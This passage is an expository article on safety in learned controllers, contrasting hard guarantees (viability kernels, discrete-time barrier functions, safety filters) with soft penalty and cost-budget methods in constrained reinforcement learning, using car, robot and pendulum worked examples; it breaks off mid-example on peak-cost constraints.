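# Hard safety certificates and soft constraints in learned controllers: what a one-step guarantee of forward invariance does and does not cover

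## Controllers, failure states and staying inside a set

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system and, after each measurement, chooses an input for it, such as a brake pressure, a motor torque or a valve opening. In a learned controller, a training procedure finds the rule that turns measurements into inputs, instead of an engineer writing it. Training can produce controllers for machines too complicated for hand-written rules, but a controller that performs well on average may still occasionally cause a crash. Engineers guard against crashes with hard constraints and soft constraints. A hard constraint forbids every input that would take the system out of a set of states in which it can always remain. A soft constraint allows every input but penalizes bad outcomes, so the controller avoids them only to the extent that the penalty makes avoiding them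 worthwhile.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop, because each action affects the next measurement. Real machines run several such loops at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor drone whose object detector processes about 30 camera frames a second, while its trajectory planner runs at about 10 cycles a second and its flight controller at about 200. One "step" therefore lasts about 100 milliseconds in the planner and about 5 milliseconds in the flight controller.

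Within a single loop, time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(k) is what determines the system's future, and the action u(k) is what the controller applies. The next state follows from both:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).

The dynamics function f describes the physics of the machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives f a third argument for disturbances such as gusts of wind. Without disturbances, the current state and action determine the next state exactly, and the basic definitions are easiest to state for this case.

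The action must come from a limited set U. Brakes have a maximum force and motors a maximum torque, and these limits cause much of the difficulty of safe control. The policy is the rule that picks the action, written u(k) = π(x(k)). Under a fixed policy, each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory.

Take a car driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. Distance alone would not do as a state, since a car 6 m from the wall at walking pace and a car 6 m from it at 10 m/s have different futures. Let the action be an acceleration u between −5 and +3 m/s², and let a step last 0.1 s. Then

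d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.1·v(k) − 0.005·u(k),
v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1·u(k),

except that a car whose speed reaches zero under braking stays where it is.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward rather than the right action for each state. The reward is a single number that the learner receives after every step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, uses the words "agent" and "environment" for what engineers call the controller and the controlled system.

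What the algorithm maximises is the return, the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Here r(k) is the reward for step k and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) write it as γ = e^(−1/τ), where τ measures the policy's effective time horizon. With τ = 100 steps, γ is about 0.99. A reward 100 steps away (10 seconds for the car) then keeps 37 percent of its weight, and a reward 500 steps away (50 seconds) keeps less than 1 percent. When outcomes are random, the algorithm maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes.

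In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans. It earns a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A flat battery is penalized but not forbidden, so, ignoring discounting, a policy that collects more than three extra cans for every rescue earns a higher total reward.

The common "model-free" kind of reinforcement learning needs no knowledge of f. The algorithm tries actions in a simulator or on the machine and favors those that lead to higher reward. This makes the method widely applicable, but it also means that training includes no analysis of where the dynamics can lead. A comparison of learning methods by Schoellig and colleagues lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning for the running system as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from outside the learning method.

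### Failed states and doomed states

The failure set contains the states that must never occur, and the permitted set contains all the others. For the car, failure means d < 0, which would put the front bumper past the surface of the wall. A car that stops just touching the wall counts as safe.

Some permitted states are already hopeless. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels

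v²/(2a)

before it stands still. At 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², that is 10 m. Now put the car 6 m from the wall. It has not hit anything, and every sensor on board would confirm this. With the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall about 0.74 s later, still moving at 6.3 m/s. In steps of 0.1 s, it passes through seven more permitted states before the eighth step lands in the failure set.

Robotics has several names for such states. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, calls a vehicle "doomed" when it is 2 m from a large wall and heading for it at 100 km/h. (The car above would need 77 m to stop from that speed.) The region contains every state from which the vehicle will eventually hit an obstacle whatever actions it takes. For a vehicle at rest, the region is the obstacle itself. The strip of doomed positions in front of the wall grows with the square of the vehicle's speed,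 and at 20 m/s it is 40 m deep. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines the same idea for moving obstacles too.

A system can be at rest inside its permitted set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the running example of a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 m, the motor can supply at most 3 newton-metres, and the permitted set allows a lean of up to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. With gravity at 10 m/s², the weight pulls the pendulum over with a torque of 20·sin θ newton-metres at angle θ. The motor can match this only up to about 0.15 radians, so it cannot stop a pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians from falling, even though that state is permitted.

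### Sets in which a system can stay

Safety over all future time requires a set that the system never leaves. A set S is *forward invariant* under a policy if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S at all later steps. This property depends on the policy as well as the set. The set of all permitted states of the car is not forward invariant under the policy "always brake fully", because the car at 6 m and 10 m/s starts inside the set and still hits the wall. The parked states, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0, are forward invariant under the same policy but not under "always accelerate".

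When the policy has not been fixed, the useful notion is *controlled invariance*. A set S is controlled invariant if every state x in S has at least one action u in U for which f(x, u) is also in S. If S also contains no failure states, control engineers call it a safe set. Controlled invariance depends on the whole set, so showing that failure can be avoided from each state does not establish it. For example, in the box of states with d at least 2.5 m and v at most 5 m/s, a car can avoid the wall from every state, because stopping from 5 m/s takes exactly 2.5 m. But the box is not controlled invariant. At 2.5 m and 5 m/s, even full braking takes the car out of the box after one step, because it is then closer than 2.5 m to the wall.

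The *viability kernel* is the largest controlled invariant set inside the permitted set. Equivalently, as Massiani and colleagues define it, it contains all states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. For the car it is the set

d ≥ v²/10.

This set is controlled invariant because full braking always keeps the car inside it. In one step of full braking, the speed drops by 0.5 m/s, and the stopping distance v²/10 and the distance to the wall both shrink by 0.1·v − 0.025. The margin d − v²/10 therefore stays the same, so it cannot become negative. (In the last step, the car comes to rest after using exactly its remaining stopping distance, so the margin is again unchanged.) No larger set would work, because a car with d < v²/10 hits the wall even under full braking, and any gentler action makes the impact worse.

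The kernel thus divides the permitted states into those from which the system can still avoid failure and those from which it can't. A trajectory can remain in the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. When the dynamics include chance, "avoid" needs a more precise definition, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that the system can stay clear of failure with probability one.

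For a car moving at 10 m/s, the kernel determines which accelerations remain open at each distance:

| Distance to the wall | Accelerations after which the car is still in the kernel |
|---|---|
| 12 m | all, from −5 to +3 m/s² |
| 11 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 10.5 m | −5 to about −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² only |
| 6 m | none |

A hard constraint built on the kernel would not restrict the policy at 12 m, but it would forbid acceleration at 11 m and require full braking at 10 m. At 6 m no action could prevent failure, so the constraint has to take effect earlier.

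The car's kernel can be written in one line of algebra, but for most machines engineers have to compute the kernel numerically. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failure states on a grid. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two state variables and a trillion for a machine with six. Schoellig and colleagues describe the computation as growing exponentially with the number of state variables. Designers therefore often use a smaller controlled invariant set that they can write down. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues construct an ellipse around the upright position that covers about 17 percent of the permitted rectangle of angles and angular velocities. The ellipse is safe, but it excludes many states from which the pendulum could also be kept safe. The opposite error is to use a set that extends beyond the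 kernel and so includes states from which no controller can prevent failure.

### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics of invariant sets is older than digital control. In May 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo presented a paper in German on the solution curves of differential equations, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo asked when a closed set contains, for each of its points, a solution that starts there and stays in the set for at least a while. His condition is that, from every point and for any margin of error, however small, the set must contain other points, arbitrarily soon afterwards, that lie within that margin of the direction in which the equation moves the state. This guarantees one solution that stays in the set, but a differential equation may have several solutions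 from the same point, so Nagumo gave further conditions under which all of them stay.

Control engineers mostly know the result in a simpler form, which *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives in its short history of the field. A barrier function h is a smooth function of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the set. When h has a nonzero slope at every boundary point, where h = 0, the set is invariant if and only if h is not decreasing at any of those points. Bony and Brezis independently rediscovered the condition around 1970.

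Nagumo's equations had no controls. Viability theory added choice, and its early applications were far from robotics. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) was thinking of economies and biological evolution, systems that nobody can predict and that can move in several ways from the same state. The theory looks for trajectories that satisfy given constraints at every instant. In Aubin's account, the current control can continue while the system is well inside the constraints. A crisis occurs when the system is at the boundary and moving outward. Then either another control turns it back, the constraints widen, or the trajectory ends.

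The idea reappeared in 2004 as a way to verify safety, in Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. They looked for a function of the state whose zero level separates an unsafe region from every trajectory that begins in a given set. Finding such a function proves the system safe without calculating the trajectories. For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for the function. Ames and colleagues remark that Prajna and Jadbabaie, too, seem to have arrived at Nagumo's theorem independently.

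A barrier certificate checks a system whose controller is already in place. The control barrier functions of the 2010s are also used to choose the actions. They underlie many of today's safety filters, which are programs that sit between a policy and a machine and replace unsafe actions. Researchers have applied them to cars, quadrotors and walking robots. They also changed where the condition applies. Nagumo's test applies only at the boundary, which is enough for continuous motion because a continuous path cannot leave a closed set without passing through its boundary. A digital controller samples the state only at separate instants. At 10 m/s the car covers a metre between samples, so it can be inside the set at one step and outside at the next without any sample falling on the boundary. In discrete time, the condition therefore has to hold at every state in the set.

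## How a condition on one step protects every later step

A digital controller chooses one action at a time. To protect all later steps, engineers place a condition on each action and prove beforehand that every state the system reaches will have an available action that meets the condition.

### The one-step condition

Let h be a function of the state, and let S be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. The value h(x) is the safety margin. If S contains no failure states, h is a *candidate* certificate, a term that Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses to separate functions that merely look suitable from functions with a proof behind them. The candidate is a *valid* discrete-time barrier function if, for some number κ with 0 < κ ≤ 1, every state x in S has at least one action u in U such that

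h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x).

This inequality is the one-step condition. With κ = 0.2, the margin may lose at most a fifth of its value in one step, so a margin of 10 may fall no lower than 8. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, in which the smallest acceptable next margin can be any strictly increasing function of the current margin that is zero at zero. The linear rule is the common choice in practice and the easiest to calculate with.

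For the car driving toward a wall, the margin h = d − v²/10 is valid for every κ, because full braking keeps h constant.

### The proof and its premises

Suppose that the system starts in S and that the controller always applies an action satisfying the one-step condition. If x(k) is in S, then h(x(k)) ≥ 0, and because h is valid, a suitable action exists. After the controller applies it,

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x(k)) ≥ 0,

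since 1 − κ is not negative. So x(k+1) is also in S, where a suitable action again exists. By induction, the state is in S at every later step, and since S contains no failure states, the system never fails.

The same inequalities, multiplied together, limit how quickly the margin can shrink. After one step at least (1 − κ)·h(x(0)) remains, after two steps at least (1 − κ)²·h(x(0)), and in general

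h(x(k)) ≥ (1 − κ)^k · h(x(0)).

Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* by applying the rule for the smallest next margin k times in a row.

While the system runs, the controller predicts only one step ahead. The work of looking further ahead went into the proof that every state of S has a suitable action, which the designer completes before the system starts. The argument rests on five premises:

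1. The system starts in S.
2. Every state of S has a suitable action, and the machine can actually produce it.
3. The function f that the controller uses to predict the next state is the true dynamics.
4. The state that the controller uses is the true state.
5. The controller checks the condition and applies a suitable action at every step.

A single lapse can void the guarantee. If the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its margin is zero and only full braking is safe. If the controller lets the car coast for one 0.1 s step, the car is then 9 m away at the same speed, with a margin of −1 m. It will hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. The third premise is especially hard for learned controllers to meet, because they often run on machines whose dynamics nobody knows exactly. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics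 Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the result for known, deterministic dynamics and adds a separate correction for the errors of a learned model.

### What κ controls

With κ = 1, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and the condition becomes

h(f(x, u)) ≥ 0.

This requires only that the next state be in S, but the induction still works. So the guarantee is permanent because a suitable action exists at every state in S, not because of the particular inequality. Wang and colleagues' definition of a discrete-time safety certificate accordingly contains no κ and requires only that S be a safe set.

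Ahmadi and colleagues state their theorem as an equivalence, but the converse, that every invariant set has a barrier function, is false because their rule requires a positive margin to stay positive, which excludes κ = 1. For example, a system that jumps to x = 0 from every x ≥ 0 never leaves the set x ≥ 0, but its margin falls to zero in one step, which violates the condition for every κ below 1. If κ = 1 is allowed, the converse follows immediately because the condition becomes the definition of controlled invariance.

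What κ does control is how fast the system may approach the boundary of S. For the car at 10 m/s, κ = 1 gives the limits already set by the viability kernel, while κ = 0.2 restricts the car earlier, with the same h and the same set:

| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration with κ = 1 | Highest acceleration with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 m | +3 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 15 m | +3 m/s² | 0 |
| 12 m | +3 m/s² | about −3.0 m/s² |
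| 11 m | 0 | about −4.0 m/s² |
| 10.5 m | about −2.5 m/s² | about −4.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With κ = 1, the condition starts to restrict the car 11.6 m from the wall, and the required braking rises from nothing to the maximum within a metre. With κ = 0.2, the restriction begins at 18.1 m and tightens gradually. Early braking is more comfortable and leaves room for error, but it also slows the car where it could safely go faster. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) recommends a smaller κ for controllers that have time to plan only a few steps, because reacting earlier partly makes up for the short horizon.

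For a fixed h, raising κ never removes suitable actions and may add some. But Kim warns that a large κ can let a machine approach the boundary so fast that it lacks the force to stop in time. This can happen when h has not been proved valid, but a valid h rules it out because every state in S then has a suitable action within U.

### An example with commanded speed

Many robots have a fast inner controller that makes them follow a commanded speed almost at once. A simple model of such a robot treats the speed s as the action and the distance d to a wall as the whole state. With steps of 0.1 s,

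d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.1·s(k).

Take h = d and κ = 0.2. The one-step condition is then d − 0.1·s ≥ 0.8·d, or

s ≤ 2·d.

At a distance of 1 m, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 2 m/s. Suppose that the policy always outputs 3 m/s and that the controller cuts this to the highest permitted speed:

| Step | Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 m | 2.00 m/s |
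| 1 | 0.800 m | 1.60 m/s |
| 2 | 0.640 m | 1.28 m/s |
| 5 | 0.328 m | 0.66 m/s |
| 10 | 0.107 m | 0.21 m/s |

The last distance is 0.8^10 m, which equals the lower bound from the proof. With κ = 1, the limit would be s ≤ 10·d, and the robot would drive at 3 m/s for three steps, slow to 1 m/s for the fourth, and come to rest touching the wall.

Proving h valid is trivial here because the action s = 0 keeps the margin constant in every state. Kim calls a system *passively safe* when it stays in its safe set under zero input, and points out that even a simple rule against entering an obstacle prevents collisions for robots with commanded speed. A successful demonstration on such a robot is therefore weak evidence that the same h would protect a machine with inertia, which keeps moving when the input is zero.

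The condition also brings a system that starts outside S back toward it. In the example, let d now be the distance to a line on the floor, and put the robot 0.5 m beyond the line, so that h = −0.5. The condition s ≤ 2·d then becomes s ≤ −1 m/s, so the robot must back out at 1 m/s or faster. If it always uses the slowest permitted speed, it is still 5 cm over the line after ten steps, and it keeps getting closer without reaching the line. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this convergence for the general condition, as does *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023).

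Convergence to S also requires actions that satisfy the condition outside S, and these may not exist. The car at 6 m and 10 m/s has a margin of −4 m, and with κ = 0.2 the condition would require a margin of at least −3.2 m at the next step. Full braking, the best action available, leaves the margin at −4 m. A system that does converge can still fail on the way to S, because the region outside S can contain failure states. A system that starts outside S may recover, but the proof's guarantee covers only systems that start inside.

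### The condition in continuous time

If time is continuous, f gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state, and the condition limits how fast the margin may fall:

∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left-hand side is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Where h = 0, the condition reduces to Nagumo's requirement that h not decrease at the boundary. If α(h) = a·h for a positive constant a, the margin h(t) is at least e^(−at)·h(0). Sampling this bound every Δt seconds, following a derivation by Wang and colleagues, gives the discrete-time condition with 1 − κ = e^(−aΔt). For example, κ = 0.2 with steps of 0.1 s corresponds to a ≈ 2.2 per second.

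The induction for discrete time uses no derivatives, so h may have kinks. When a machine has several limits, the designer can therefore take the smallest of the separate margins as h. One action must then satisfy the condition for all the limits together. Having a valid function for each limit is not enough, since hard braking may protect a car from the obstacle ahead but cause a collision from behind.

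The continuous-time theorem needs more regularity. In Wang and colleagues' version, h must be continuously differentiable with a nonzero gradient wherever h = 0, and the controller must be locally Lipschitz. That is, near any state, the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Simple examples show how the guarantee can fail without these conditions.

Suppose x decreases at a constant rate of 1, so the system leaves the set x ≥ 0 as soon as it reaches zero. The margin h = x³ then changes at the rate −3x². If α(h) = 3h^(2/3), then −α(h) is also −3x², and the condition holds throughout the set. The condition still allows the exit because the gradient of h is zero at x = 0. The designer can drop the requirement on the gradient if the condition also holds in a region around the set, with α extended to negative margins.

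The Lipschitz requirement rules out a different problem. Let x change at the rate −2√|x|, and take h = x. The condition holds on x ≥ 0 with α(h) = 2√h. But two solutions start at x = 0. One stays there, and the other, x = −t², leaves the set at once. Lipschitz dynamics have only one solution from each starting point, and *Characterizing Safety* (2019) assumes them in its statement of Nagumo's theorem. Kim notes that controllers in practice can break this assumption, since an optimisation program may switch abruptly from one action to another as the state changes. Wabersich and colleagues define control barrier functions with a strict inequality, so that some action always satisfies the condition with a margin, which helps keep the resulting controller Lipschitz.

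### The safety filter as an optimisation

A safety filter uses the one-step condition to correct a policy. At every step, it takes the policy's action π(x) and solves the problem

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over u in U, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x).

If the policy's action satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest action that does. When the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the policy outputs +3 m/s², a filter with κ = 0.2 applies about −3.0 m/s² instead, while a filter with κ = 1 would pass the +3 m/s² unchanged. Because h is valid, some action satisfies the condition at every state in S, whatever the policy outputs, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody has analysed.

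The filter has to solve this problem within one control step. This is easiest when the problem is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, because fast and reliable solvers exist. In continuous time, many machines have dynamics that are linear in the action, even if they are complicated functions of the state. The rate of change of h is then also linear in the action, and if the limits that define U are linear too, the filter is a quadratic program. For actions without limits, Wang and colleagues give the solution as a formula. When the policy's action falls short of the condition by r, the filter adds r·p/‖p‖² to it, where the vector p contains the effect of each component of the action on the rate of change of h. This is the smallest correction that removes the shortfall.

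Discrete time is less convenient, because the action passes through both f and h. For the car at 10 m/s, the next margin is

d − 11 − 0.205·u − 0.001·u²,

and the squared term makes the constraint quadratic. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same change, from a quadratic program to one with quadratic constraints, when the filter moves to discrete time. Schoellig and colleagues give the general rule that the problem is convex if h(f(x, u)) is a concave function of u, as it is for linear dynamics and a concave h. Without convexity, a solver may return an action that is not the nearest, or miss a suitable action altogether.

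A learned model can avoid this difficulty. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, add nonlinear functions of the state to the state itself and fit a linear model that predicts all of these quantities. If h is also linear in them, the discrete-time filter is again a quadratic program, although the model is only an approximation. A controller with only a few possible actions needs no solver. Ahmadi and colleagues test every action and choose the one with the highest immediate reward among those that satisfy the condition.

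### Other ways to obtain a certificate

The filter requires a valid h, and for many machines finding one is the hard part. Some designers train a neural network to serve as h, but then they need to prove that the network is valid. Two older methods derive h from the machine's dynamics.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes h as the solution of an optimisation over all future actions. The designer starts from a function l(x) that is negative exactly on the failure set, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest l that the system will encounter if the controller does everything it can to keep that smallest value high. In discrete time, V satisfies

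V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

V(x) is therefore never larger than the best value available at the next step, so some action always keeps V from falling. This makes V a valid barrier function for every κ, and the set where V ≥ 0 is the entire viability kernel. For the car with l = d, V = d − v²/10, the function used above.

The usual reachability filter passes any action that leads to a state with V ≥ 0 and otherwise switches to the action with the highest next value. This uses the condition with κ = 1, but the filter switches abruptly instead of choosing the nearest suitable action. In the pendulum simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, computing V on a 101 by 201 grid took about a minute on a laptop. The switching caused some rapid jumps in the motor torque. A filter based on a hand-designed barrier function removed these jumps, but its safe set was noticeably smaller.

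A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. At every step, it searches for a plan of N actions in which the first action is as close as possible to the policy's, every state is permitted, and the final state lies in a *terminal set*, a small controlled invariant set that the designer already knows. The filter applies the first action, discards the rest and plans again. A new plan always exists, because the filter can drop the first action from the old plan and append one that keeps the system in the terminal set. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. The proof is again by induction, and the guarantee again holds at every later step because the terminal set is controlled invariant.

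A longer plan enlarges the region that the filter can protect. For the car, the parked states can serve as the terminal set. Ten steps of full braking remove 5 m/s, so a ten-step filter covers only speeds up to 5 m/s, and a twenty-step filter covers speeds up to 10 m/s. The pendulum simulation tested all the filters on a policy that repeatedly drove the pendulum towards its limits. The 20-step predictive filter altered the policy's torque least overall, and the 2-step one altered it most. The 20-step filter required several orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

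## Soft constraints: penalties and cost budgets

When nobody has a valid h for a machine, the designer can still discourage failure through the training objective. These soft methods aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraint, but they do not override the learner's actions during training (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*).

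### A price for failure

The simplest soft constraint subtracts a penalty from the reward. Let c(x, u) be a cost, for example 1 on a step with a crash and 0 on every other step. The learner then receives

r(x, u) − w·c(x, u),

where the fixed weight w is the price of a crash in units of reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the sum of these rewards without modification.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The fast route earns 10 on average, but 5 percent of trips end in a crash. The slow route earns 8 and never leads to a crash. With a penalty of w per crash, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.05·w on average, so the robot prefers it as long as w is below 40. Raising w from 39 to 41 therefore cuts the robot's crash rate from 5 percent to zero.

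The penalty thus sets how much reward offsets a crash, but it does not limit the number of crashes. To choose w well, the designer would need to know the crash probability. If the fast route led to a crash on 4 percent of trips, the threshold would be 50, and a weight of 45 would no longer keep the robot off that route. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that the right weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner usually does not know.

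### A price for lost margin

A crash penalty arrives only after the crash, when the decisive mistake may be several seconds old. A designer who has a candidate h can penalise violations of the one-step condition instead:

r(x, u) − w·max{0, (1 − κ)·h(x) − h(f(x, u))}.

When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, its margin is 2 m. With κ = 0.2, the margin after the next step should be at least 1.6 m. Accelerating at 3 m/s² leaves 0.38 m, a shortfall of 1.22 m. Coasting leaves 1 m, a shortfall of 0.6 m, and braking at 3 m/s² incurs no penalty. The learner therefore receives graded feedback long before any impact. It can calculate the shortfall from the state the car actually reaches, so it doesn't need a model.

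Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, sort the literature by how the certificate is used in the learning loop, for example as a reward, a training loss, a constraint or a filter. The guarantee depends on this choice, even for the same h. When h appears only in the reward, the policy can violate the condition whenever doing so raises its total reward despite the penalty. The proof of forward invariance then no longer applies, even if h is valid.

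### A budget for expected cost

Instead of a price, the designer can specify how much cost is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process is a control problem with random outcomes, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and in which the learner must

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

Here R(π) is the policy's expected return, C(π) is its expected total cost, usually discounted like the reward, and b is the budget. With a budget of 0.01 crashes per trip, the delivery robot does best by taking the fast route on a randomly chosen fifth of its trips. It then crashes on 1 percent of trips and earns 8.4 on average.

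The usual solution method turns the budget back into a price, but one that training adjusts. It uses the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − b),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". In round n of training, the algorithm makes two updates:

1. It improves the policy for the reward r − λ(n)·c, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The term λ·b does not depend on the policy and drops out.
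2. It estimates C(π) from the resulting episodes and sets λ(n+1) = max{0, λ(n) + η·(C(π) − b)}, where η is a step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. In the delivery robot example, suppose η = 100, λ starts at 0, and the fast route wins ties. Each round on the fast route exceeds the budget by 0.04 and raises λ by 4. Each round on the slow route stays 0.01 below the budget and lowers λ by 1. The first eleven rounds all use the fast route. After that, λ cycles through 44, 43, 42, 41 and 40, with the slow route at the first four values and the fast route at 40. Over each cycle, the average return is 8.4 and the average crash rate is 0.01, exactly the budget. But the policy in any single round has a crash rate of either zero or 0.05, five times the budget.

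### What meeting the budget guarantees

A budget bounds an average over trajectories. A budget of 0.01 expected crashes per episode permits an average of one crash per hundred episodes, and a robot that makes 100 independent trips at this rate has a 63 percent chance of at least one crash. The budget also does not restrict which episodes fail. A policy may crash every time it starts from a particular position, as long as no more than 1 percent of episodes start there.

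Discounting weakens the bound further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 459, 46 seconds into the car's journey, adds less than 0.01 to the discounted cost. A policy that is certain to crash at that step therefore meets a discounted budget of 0.01.

No condition applies to any individual step, so the policy can still accelerate in a state where only full braking is safe. The budget is also not enforced during training, when the policy may be unsafe because the current λ is too low, as *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes. In the experiments of *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017, is better at keeping to the budget during training. It limits each update so that the new policy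 stays within the budget up to a bounded error, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). The budget still applies to expected cost, so it does not constrain individual steps.

The expectation is also taken over the starting states and dynamics used in training. If the wind, the load or the floor changes, C(π) changes too, and the method does not guarantee that it stays below b.

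### The zero duality gap

Replacing a constraint with a price could in principle lose something. For any λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. A policy that meets the budget has C(π) − b ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore never below the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the distance between that return and the lowest value of D. For the delivery robot,

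D(λ) = max{10 − 0.05·λ, 8} + 0.01·λ,

which is lowest at λ = 40, where it equals 8.4. The gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for expected-cost problems in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below the budget (*Slater's condition*). The result is surprising at first, because return and cost are non-convex functions of the policy. But both are linear in the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends on each combination of state and action. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget. It follows that if the penalty is proportional to cost minus budget, some weight gives the penalized problem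 the same optimal value as the constrained one.

A neural network can't represent every policy, so for learned controllers the gap is only approximately zero. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

The theorem compares two optimal values. It does not guarantee that the policy from the last round of training meets the budget. In the delivery robot example, the gap is zero, yet a designer who stops training at λ = 40 gets a policy that crashes on one trip in twenty. Paternain and colleagues also prove that the alternating updates converge, but that result is about the value D(λ), not the cost of the final policy.

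Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which no fixed reward weights ensure that maximising the reward satisfies the constraints. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step achieves this. Suppose instead that the agent maximises a reward of 1 for each step at the base and λ for each step in either region. If λ is below 1, it spends half its time at the base, leaving less than the two thirds that the regions require. If λ is above 1, it can stay in one region for ever. If λ is 1, every policy gets the same reward, so maximising it doesn't single out the right one. If the two regions have different rewards, the agent neglects the one with the lower reward.

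One remedy is to train a policy that takes the multipliers as extra inputs, and to keep updating them while the machine runs. The long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, but the behaviour over any short period may violate them.

Recent theory still has this limitation. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) bound the reward loss and the constraint violation averaged over all training rounds. They state that the bounds do not cover individual rounds or the final policy. A designer could install a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, and its expected cost would then obey the average bound. For the delivery robot, this would mean a one-in-five chance of installing the policy that crashes on 5 percent of trips. Other work, including *Augmented Lagrangian Method for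 Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), seeks guarantees for the final policy.

### Limits on the worst moment

Total cost is a poor measure of danger when one severe violation can destroy the machine. An alternative is to limit the peak cost, the highest cost at any point along a trajectory. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this constraint the duality gap can be positive even when Slater's condition holds.

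In their example, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. If it continues, it faces the same choice at the next step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. A policy that stops with probability p at each step has an expected peak cost of (1 − p)/2, since the peak is 0.5 unless the agent stops immediately. So p must be at least 0.2, and the best return is

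(8 − 4·0.2)/(0.1 + 0.9·0.2) ≈ 25.7.

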